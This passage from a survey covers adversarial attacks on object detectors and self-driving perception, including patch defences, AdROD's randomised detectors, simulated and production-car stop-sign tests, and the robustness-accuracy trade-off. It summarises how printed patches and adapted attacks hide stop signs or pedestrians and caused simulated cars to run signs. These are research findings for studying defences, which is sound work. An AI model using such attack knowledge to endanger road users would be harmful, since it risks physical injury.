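The second stage can also undo the gains of the first. With the AdamW optimiser and the detector's normal learning rate for the backbone, mAP under the class attack was only 21.2%. Reducing the backbone's rate to a tenth of that gave the 32.2% in the table, and freezing the backbone gave 30.0%.

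This second stage takes about as long as ordinary training. The program repeats each batch four times, and each backward pass gives gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so it can update the perturbation and the network together. Full PGD training with ten steps took about ten times as long and reached almost the same result (32.4%). Adversarially training the backbone takes three or four times as long as ordinary training on ImageNet, but several such backbones are public.

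Li and colleagues found similar robustness in three very different designs: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS and the transformer DN-DETR. They then moved computation from the box-predicting parts to the backbone, which raised Faster R-CNN's mAP under the class attack from 32.4% to 33.3% without slowing it down.

Small objects remain poorly protected. On COCO, under the class attack, the three detectors with a robust ResNet-50 had an average precision of 5% to 6% on small objects and 22% to 27% on large ones, averaged over ten IoU thresholds. A car's detector would therefore probably do worst on distant pedestrians, who look small in the image. The attacks mostly made the detectors miss objects or report objects in the background.

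The attacker in these tests knew the whole network and used its full gradient, which makes the attack adaptive for a defence that consists only of training. But the tests used three versions of PGD, which are a narrower test than AutoAttack. Li and colleagues rejected AutoAttack as too slow and partly specific to classifiers. The robust figures may therefore fall further under a broader attack.

Later work extends the approach to patches. *PBCAT* (2025) starts from the same kind of backbone, which it calls a requirement for successful adversarial training of detectors. It trained Faster R-CNN in 44 hours, but left out YOLO because no suitable backbone was available. Training against patches is also difficult because, according to *IPG* (2025), a patch can go in so many places in an image that optimising a new one at every training step is impractical.

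### LipSSD

Adversarial training prepares a network for the attacks used in training. Lébé and colleagues limited how much the output of LipSSD's layers can change when their input changes. The limits cover the backbone, the extra layers that produce features at several scales, and the part that predicts classes, but not the part that predicts boxes. Nearly all of the limited layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The convolutions are close to orthogonal, and the nonlinear function preserves the overall size of its input values because it sorts them within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero.

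A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies the output of each convolution by a fixed factor, which loosens the limits but improves clean accuracy. The table gives results without adversarial training. The budgets are ℓ2 lengths. A vanishing attack is designed to make the detector miss objects.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean mAP | Class attack | Location attack | Vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
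| PASCAL VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 7.4% | 16.4% | 19.5% |
| | LipSSD | 56.6% | 16.6% | 33.2% | 37.4% |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 53.8% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| | LipSSD | 76.8% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 16.0% |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 24.4% |
| | LipSSD | 94.8% | 22.4% | 20.3% | 47.7% |

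On KITTI's road images, LipSSD lost three points of clean mAP and nearly tripled its mAP under the class attack. But the attack was limited to a tiny change, with an ℓ2 length of 1. Spread evenly over a 1,024 × 1,024 image, that changes each value by about a seventh of one brightness step. On PASCAL VOC's 300 × 300 images, the limit was an ℓ2 length of 3, or about 1.5 steps per value when spread evenly, and LipSSD lost 22 points of clean mAP.

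Part of that loss probably comes from the lack of pretraining. LipSSD's orthogonal layers can't reuse the weights of an ordinary ImageNet backbone, so it has to learn everything from the detection images. Lébé and colleagues suggest pretraining a Lipschitz-limited backbone on ImageNet, which would bring their approach closer to that of Li and colleagues.

The limits can be combined with adversarial training. Lébé and colleagues trained both SSD and SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's method and compared them on PASCAL VOC at an ℓ2 budget of 5. SLipSSD had a slightly lower mAP than SSD under the class attack used in training (13.2% against 16.8%), but did better under attacks not used in training. Under one that changes labels, its mAP was 53.7%, compared with 38.4% for SSD. On clean images, mAP was 61.2% for SLipSSD and 64.1% for SSD.

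All the attacks were white-box and ran for 40 to 100 steps, but there was no separate adaptive attack. This is less worrying than for many defences, because layers that preserve the size of the gradient are unlikely to hide it from PGD. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary SSD, and the trained network runs at the same speed. Despite the Lipschitz limits, Lébé and colleagues state that their work "does not provide a certified detector".

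### Finding and erasing the patch

Many defences against patches look for a suspicious region and remove it before the detector sees the image. They differ mainly in what they count as suspicious:

- Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply.
- Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, meaning areas whose pixel values are unusually hard to predict.
- Segment-and-Complete (SAC) trains a network to mark patch pixels, then fills in the rest of the patch's shape.
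- PatchZero also marks the patch pixels, and repaints them with the average pixel value.

An attacker can respond by making a patch that doesn't look suspicious. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences using YOLO-small, a compact YOLO model. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, where an attack succeeds in a frame if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or places its box badly. The patches were designed against the undefended detector, so none of these attacks is adaptive.

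| Object and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, standard | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, smooth texture | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 61.4 | 24.7 |
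| **Clean mAP** | 56.2 | 47.2 | 55.8 | – | 53.9 | 54.1 |

SAC works well on the square patches it was designed for, but it made no difference on stop signs and little on a rectangular patch. LGS and Jedi made the smooth patch more effective than it was with no defence, presumably because they damaged useful parts of the image and left the patch intact. A detector adversarially trained against patches on stop signs also gained almost nothing when the patch was on a person. ObjectSeeker, the certified defence from the last section, let 65.1% of the standard stop-sign attacks through, since these patches cover part of the sign.

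*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ran adaptive attacks on a range of patch defences. The attacks easily bypassed SAC but left a defence called PAD largely unaffected. PAD uses SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, to find patches by looking for regions whose content doesn't fit their surroundings. The paper's explanation for PAD's success is that SAM's complexity makes the gradients hard to optimise. This is a reason for caution, because hard-to-use gradients also protected many classifier defences until someone found a way round them. It may also be harder to make a patch that blends in with its surroundings, which would be a sounder reason for PAD's robustness.

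### AdROD: a new network for every frame

AdROD changes the detector faster than an attacker can adapt to it, rather than looking for the patch. For each frame, a hypernetwork (a network that produces the weights of another network) turns fresh random numbers into a set of new detectors.

Generating every weight would take a hypernetwork of 635 million parameters for YOLO-small. AdROD generates only a correction to the original weights of each layer:

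Θ′ = Θ + BA,

where A and B are narrow matrices. If Θ is a 512 × 512 matrix, it has 262,144 entries. With the width of 4 that Wu and colleagues chose, A and B have only 4,096 between them. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

AdROD also scrambles the image for each detector, using the same random numbers to shuffle the pixels within each 4 × 4 block. The hypernetwork learns to generate detectors that each work on images shuffled their own way. Training uses only clean images and penalises generated detectors that are too alike. In a test that kept every box found by any of ten detectors, 61.3% of stop-sign attacks succeeded when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the scrambling varied, and 19.5% when both did.

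Keeping every box also keeps every detector's false reports, and clean mAP fell to 42.4%. AdROD-I, the version that runs all the time, uses disagreement between the detectors to separate real objects from false reports. A patch rarely fools all ten detectors equally, so their scores for a hidden stop sign vary widely, while harmless false reports tend to get similar scores. AdROD-I keeps the confident boxes and the ten less confident ones on which the detectors disagree most, then merges them with the original detector's output. This raises clean mAP to 54.1%.

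AdROD-II saves computing power by running only the original detector and a tracker at first. An object that drives out of view usually shrinks or becomes covered before it disappears, so if a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates new detectors one at a time until one finds it.

Wu and colleagues measured speed on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The undefended YOLO-small processed 66.9 frames a second, and AdROD-I processed 5.4. AdROD-II ran at about full speed without an attack and at 13.9 frames a second during one. Even under attack, AdROD-II stays within the limit of 100 milliseconds per frame that they cite for driving, but AdROD-I exceeds it, at about 185 milliseconds.

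In an outdoor test, a camera approached a stop sign with a printed patch, starting 20 metres away. Between 8 and 4 metres, the patch fooled the undefended detector in every frame. Over the whole approach, it succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. Both defences did worse in a security challenge run by a third party, where the sign looked smaller. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. These percentages match whole counts out of 29 frames, so the sample was probably very small.

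They also simulated a car that had to stop at a sign with a patch. With either version, the car made every stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it occasionally missed a stop with AdROD-II because it passed the sign before the tracker had processed enough frames. It missed none with AdROD-I, even when the simulation updated its detections only five to ten times a second.

### How strong was the attack on AdROD?

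Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can put a visible pattern on or near an object but can't alter the camera's digital images. In the strong version, the attacker knows the entire defence except the random numbers drawn while the car is driving. The usual rule for adaptive attacks allows this exception.

AdROD-I was tested against two adaptive attacks. The first samples its own detectors from the hypernetwork and looks for a patch that fools them on average. With two sampled detectors per step, the attack success rate on stop signs rose from 19.5% to 25.7%. The second also tries to make the detectors agree, so that AdROD-I won't detect a disagreement, but it was less successful.

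The first attack's success rate fell to 15.3% when it sampled ten detectors per step instead of two. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to one patch having to fool more detectors at once. But the defence draws new detectors for every frame, so a larger sample should give the attacker a better estimate of what works against it. Since the attack got weaker instead, it probably did not find the best patch available. Averaging over many random draws has broken randomised classifier defences before, so 25.7% may be well below what a more careful attacker could achieve.

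Neither attack targets the trigger in AdROD-II, which starts the defence when the tracker loses an object. If a patch already hides the sign when it first comes into view, the tracker never follows the sign and so never starts the defence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the generated detectors at regular intervals as a fallback. AdROD also offers no protection against attacks that create false objects.

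### Why the results are hard to compare

The same training method can produce very different results. For SSD on PASCAL VOC at ε = 8/255, Zhang and Wang reported 48.0% clean mAP and 29.1% under the class attack, while Li and colleagues measured 55.3% and 19.6%. When Lébé and colleagues trained it with an ℓ2 budget, changing the optimiser and removing batch normalisation, a common type of layer, raised clean mAP from 46.6% to 64.1% and more than doubled mAP under the class attack. These differences are larger than many of the improvements claimed for new defences.

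Differences in attack budget also make results hard to compare. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 300 × 300 colour image allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 16.3, more than five times the budget of 3 in the LipSSD table. One detector may therefore have a higher attacked mAP only because it faced a weaker attack.

Researchers also measure an attack's effect in different ways. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence score of a correct box from 0.9 to 0.4. AdROD uses a confidence threshold of 0.3, so the attack fails. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (2026) uses 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes, so the same attack succeeds. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for detectors that find cars in aerial images, mainly measures average confidence and would record a drop of 0.5.

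Object detectors do not yet seem to have an equivalent of RobustBench, which has one public ranking, fixed budgets and a standard set of attacks. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists such a benchmark for driving as future work. The 2025 comparison of patch defences and the 2026 framework each apply common rules to part of the field. The framework also covers vision-language models. It prompts them for one box per image and counts a malformed answer as a missed object.

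## What do attacks on a detector do to a self-driving car?

Researchers tested five published combinations of attack and object detector on a simulated car. The attacks were all designed to hide stop signs, but none made the car run a stop sign. Similar attacks mostly failed against four production cars. A car has many chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and detecting it once may be enough to make the car stop. But when researchers adapted the attacks to the whole driving system, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials.

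### From a missed frame to a missed stop

In a conventional self-driving system, the object detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links boxes of the same object across successive frames. The system may combine the result with lidar, radar or a stored map. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into steering and braking.

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 15 metres a second, and its camera records 30 frames a second. To hide the sign for one second, an attack must fool the detector in 30 consecutive frames, while the car travels 15 metres. If the attack had a 90% chance of succeeding in each frame, independently of the others, it would succeed in all 30 about 4% of the time. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the real chance is probably higher.

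The tracker can also drop the sign sooner than that. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares trackers' rules for adding and dropping objects. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, adds an object only after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses, or 0.2 seconds in this example. A tracker from a research paper drops an object only after 40 misses, or 1.3 seconds, so it would still be tracking the sign after a one-second loss.

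The effect of losing the sign depends on where the car loses it. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop from this speed. If it loses the sign between 45 and 30 metres away, it still has 11 metres to spare. If it loses the sign between 34 and 19 metres away and has not yet begun to brake, Apollo's tracker needs another four frames, or 2 metres, to accept the sign again. The car then stops almost 2 metres too late.

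### Early tests with printed signs

Eykholt and colleagues describe the best-known sticker attack on stop signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They filmed a sign with a phone mounted on a car, starting about 75 metres away and driving towards it on a straight track at up to 20 mph. They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and gave it to a small classifier that distinguished 17 kinds of road sign. The classifier labelled the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of these frames. It labelled a clean stop sign correctly every time.

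This test did not use an object detector to find the sign, and no car acted on the answer. A reply from the same year states its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

*ShapeShifter* (2018) describes three altered signs that fooled an object detector, Faster R-CNN. The researchers placed each printed sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph, from about 60 metres away. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the first altered sign in one of 405 frames and never recognised the other two, which were tested over 445 and 367 frames. In most frames it reported nothing where the altered sign stood. However, the attack had been designed for this one network, and most of the eight other detectors the researchers tried still recognised the signs in most photographs.

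*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. It showed that such attacks were possible outside the laboratory, but not how many cars they would work on.

### Does a hidden sign lead to a violation?

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size stop signs carrying published attacks and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 metres away down to 4. They measured how often each object detector found the sign in each stretch of road. They then ran a driving simulator in which the car missed the sign at the measured rates. The car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner, and a speed controller of the kind used in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

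The attacks fooled the object detector in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the combination of attack and object detector, but the car never ran the stop sign. They mostly worked at long range, where the car did not yet need to brake. For example, one attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign in most frames beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the object detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, so its tracker always picked up the sign in time.

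They next adapted two of the attacks, known as RP₂ and FTE, to concentrate on the distances at which the car has to decide to brake:

| Attack and object detector | Frames fooled, original | Frames fooled, adapted | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
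| | | | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| | | | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| | | | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The share of frames fooled is a poor guide to the outcome. The original RP₂ attack fooled 71.2% of frames and caused no violations, while the adapted FTE attack on YOLOv5 fooled only 62.3% and caused a violation in every run at 35 mph. (The table leaves out three combinations in which the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.)

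The zeros in the fifth column also depend on how hard the car can brake. In a test of FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, which lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres. The original attack then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking rule and 50% with the rule from Autoware, another open-source driving system. A car that brakes gently for passenger comfort therefore has a smaller safety margin against an attack that works at long range.

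Pedestrians were at greater risk than the stop-sign results suggest. A published attack printed on a T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and the adapted version in 82%. The comparison did not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the car might have hit the pedestrian in some of these runs anyway. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion, based on stop signs and hard braking, that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system.

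The simulator may also have made hiding a sign too difficult, because it decided at random in each frame whether the object detector missed the sign. If the detector finds a sign in 90.4% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in every frame of a given six-frame run is less than one in a million. On a real road, a reflection or an awkward angle can affect many frames in a row, so a tracker could lose the sign more easily. On the other hand, the attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the object detector, which would be unusual for a production car.

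### Tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They don't say which cars were affected, but the four were among five models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both.

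The researchers did not have access to the cars' networks, so they built three published attacks using two public object detectors and checked whether the resulting signs also fooled the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. The test therefore measured sign recognition, not whether a car would stop by itself.

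Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred these attacks between research models. One of the attacks had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it did not work on any of these four.

Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time. The 84 failures together are much stronger evidence that the attacks do not transfer well to production cars. The brands that might have been tested account for a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States, but the study covered only one model from each of four brands.

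The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon light. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with just over three seconds at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph). An attack on a slow car therefore has to keep the sign hidden for much longer.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested whether cars still respond to a sign after it is hidden. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These cars seem to store a sign's position until they have passed it, whereas a typical tracker drops an object within three seconds.

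With this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If the approach contains m such moments, and the attack succeeds in each with probability x, the chances are

hiding a real sign: xᵐ, creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success at each of five moments, it has a 3% chance of hiding the sign at all five and a 97% chance of creating a false sign at at least one.

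Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to recalculate the success rates of published attacks from outdoor measurements. One attack method has a version that hides signs and another that creates false ones. When the attacker knew the network, the hiding version fooled the detector in 87.1% of frames, about three times as many as the creating version. With memory taken into account, hiding succeeded 45.1% of the time and creating a false sign succeeded 87.6% of the time. When the researchers transferred the attacks to other networks, the rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creating. These figures are calculations for research models, and nobody tested false-sign attacks on the four cars.

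Memory does not explain the pattern of results on the production cars, although Wang and colleagues call it a potential major factor. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. The simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks is that they were built on public networks and did not fool the cars' own networks.

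Sign memory makes it easier to defend against hiding attacks and harder to defend against false signs. A defence against hiding only has to reveal the sign for about a second, early enough for the car to brake, while a defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach. ObjectSeeker and AdROD are therefore strongest against hiding attacks, where a car with sign memory least needs help, and do not protect against false objects.

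### Lidar, radar and maps

The effect of adding a second sensor depends on how the car combines the two. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false obstacle. If the car brakes only when both agree, the attacker needs to fool only one to hide the pedestrian. Each rule reduces one risk but increases the other, and no simple rule removes both.

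In their simulation study, Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections against lidar. They say this would make attacks harder but would not be a fundamental defence, and cite 2021 work by Cao and colleagues on objects designed to be invisible to both sensors. COMMIT's results for models that combine the two sensors are consistent with this view.

Lidar and radar can't read signs. A map of permanent stop signs could make up for this, but it wouldn't cover temporary signs at roadworks. The rooftop tests could not measure this benefit because no map contained the researchers' signs. Of the 13 leading car brands in the United States known to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only cameras as its source in their manuals or on their websites.

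Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that sensor fusion and planning can amplify a perception error rather than correct it, and they point to Tesla's decision to leave out lidar and radar. The experiments above suggest more specifically that tracking and memory tend to suppress brief misses, but if the detector falsely detects a sign for one second, memory can retain it for a minute.

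No certificate yet covers this whole chain. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues ask in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* whether a complete car would be easier to certify than its parts, because one module can compensate for another, or harder, because it is more complex. Sign memory gives some reason for optimism about hiding attacks, because a proof would need to cover only one stretch of the approach long enough for the car to register the sign. But that stretch must end before the car has to brake, when the sign is still small in the image and object detectors are least robust.

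### Steering, drivers and language models

An attack can misdirect a car without hiding or creating an object. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane markings onto the track in front of small research cars and caused large steering errors. The cars had one camera and no second sensor to check it against, drove at 1 to 2 metres a second, and steered directly from the output of a single network. The digital attacks in the same study assume that the attacker has already broken into the car's software, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to put a sticker on a sign. The study also cites earlier work by Sato and colleagues, in which a patch on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

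Drivers and emergency systems provide another layer of protection, though a car without a driver has only the emergency systems. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulated patch attacks together with several safety mechanisms and found that timely action by the driver or by automatic systems was important for preventing accidents, but that the interventions could conflict.

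Some newer driving systems replace much of the conventional chain with a vision-language model, which interprets the camera images and decides what the car should do. Researchers have begun to attack these models in simulation:

- *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a camouflage pattern that caused wrong driving commands in several models.
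- *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares camera-only models in CARLA. One patch is meant to hide a pedestrian at a crossing, and another to disturb steering on a highway. The model's decisions move the simulated car, so the test includes the consequences of each error.
- *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons in words before it acts. It notes that most earlier attacks on models of this type targeted robot arms and models without explicit reasoning.

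The results for conventional cars may not carry over to models that go directly from images to driving decisions. Such a model may have no separate tracker or sign memory to compensate when the sign is missed for several frames. But it may also infer from the rest of the scene, such as the junction itself, that it should stop even when it can't recognise the sign.

All these experiments took place in simulators, in car parks or on test tracks, so they cannot show whether an adversarial example has ever caused a crash on a public road. Attributing a crash to one would be difficult, because investigators would need the camera's recorded images and the altered object, and would have to show that the car would have recognised the object without the alteration.

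## Why is a robust perception system not necessarily an accurate one?

A perception system is robust if its output stays the same when the image changes slightly, but that output may be wrong. A model that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust, yet it misses every pedestrian. Robustness can also cause errors, because a model trained to ignore small changes may ignore one that matters. Fog, glare and unfamiliar objects can change an image far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so robustness within those budgets does not cover them.

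### Stability and truth

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) defines a classifier as robust at an image if no allowed change to the image alters the predicted label, and astute if that label is also correct. Certified accuracy requires a proof of astuteness, so a model that always answers "no pedestrian" gets no credit for images with pedestrians.

A model that always answers "no pedestrian" has 99% certified accuracy at any perturbation budget if only 1% of the test images contain a pedestrian. Yang and colleagues warn that an average over all classes can hide failures on a rare one, and suggest that a model should keep its accuracy on each class separately.

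A car on the road has no true labels to check against, so it can tell whether a label is certified but not whether it is correct. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of test images correctly with a certificate and 5% incorrectly with a certificate, and has no certificate for the rest. If images from the road resemble the test set, about 92% of the certified labels will be correct (60 out of 65). This figure is a statistical estimate, and the certificates don't guarantee it if the road images are different.

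Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate for an image is the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently gives. A car could treat such an image with more caution, since a small change to it might change its classification. This holds only if the attacker's budget is unknown.

### When a model ignores a real change

The usual adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing the object, but a model can also fail by giving the same answer when the object has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues described this second error in 2018 as excessive invariance. They looked for images with different content that produce the same output in one of a network's hidden layers, with no limit on the size of the change.

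In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such errors within the budgets that robust models are supposed to withstand. They used MNIST digits because no other vision task had models robust to large changes. For each digit, a program searched the dataset for the most similar image of a different digit, after trying small shifts and rotations. It then made the original as similar to that image as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand.

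Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%. Another version of the program could change a pixel by any amount but minimised the number of pixels it changed. It succeeded on 55% of images, altering about 26 pixels on average in those images.

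They then tested a network that had 87% certified accuracy at the same budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as its certificates would suggest, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they assumed that no change within the budget could turn one digit into another.

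Undefended networks did better on this test. Among the images that people relabelled after a change of up to 0.3 (only about 21), an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Smaller training budgets reduced the problem, but even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but not enough to close the gap.

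A budget of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, far more than the 8 steps common in work on colour images. But even at 8 steps, each of the three raters in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues was at least 21 percentage points less accurate on the altered CIFAR-10 images than on the originals.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that erasing a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change, so the problem can arise in driving. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 10 × 25 pixels and differs from the dark road behind by 0.1 in each colour value. Adding the pedestrian to an image of the empty road changes 750 values by 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of √750 × 0.1, or about 2.7. If a smoothed classifier labels the empty road "no pedestrian" with a certified radius of 3.0, it is guaranteed to give the same answer, and so miss the pedestrian, when the pedestrian is there.

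### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust classifiers are usually less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* compared the 186 robust models in RobustBench with ordinary networks, matching the architecture where possible:

| Test | Robust models | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
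| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure was available for the exact one. Among the exact matches, the losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or a fault of current training methods.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. Each input has one reliable feature that points to the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak features that each lean only slightly towards it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Each alone is right about 51% of the time. Their average also has a mean of 0.03, but its standard deviation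 is only 0.01, so it is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 changes the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature has a value of 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and good robust accuracy here. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and a classifier with a 1% error rate can misclassify at most a fifth of them. In the other four-fifths, it must follow the weak features over the reliable one. An attacker can create the same conflict in the remaining 95% of cases by shifting the weak features. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the original 5%, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, and is wrong. Its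 robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. When the reliable feature already indicates the wrong class, shifting the weak features makes the input look like an ordinary member of that class. It is then debatable whether the original label is still correct, as with the altered digits.

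Yang and colleagues argue that real images don't resemble this example. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training images of different classes was 0.212, or 54 brightness steps, compared with a usual budget of 8. In three other datasets, the smallest distance was also at least three times the usual budget, after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images from two of them.

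If the classes really are 54 steps apart, there is a perfect classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closest possible member. An attacked image is at most 8 steps from its own class and at least 46 from any other, so its label stays correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic".

However, building their classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and training images are only a sample. One CIFAR-10 network they adversarially trained had 93.5% robust accuracy under PGD on its training images but 43.5% on new ones. Adding dropout narrowed the gap. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it raised one TRADES network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%.

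Newer experiments also suggest that training methods cause part of the accuracy loss. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images so close to a class boundary that a tenth of the usual attack budget could change their label. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. Some of the usual accuracy loss therefore seems unnecessary for robustness.

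How much clean accuracy a network loses in becoming robust also depends on the mix of unaltered and attacked images in its training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), raising the share of unaltered CIFAR-10 images in training made a large network 0.4 points more accurate on clean images and 1.6 points less accurate against perturbations of 8/255. In a smaller network, both accuracies rose. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest a fixed trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

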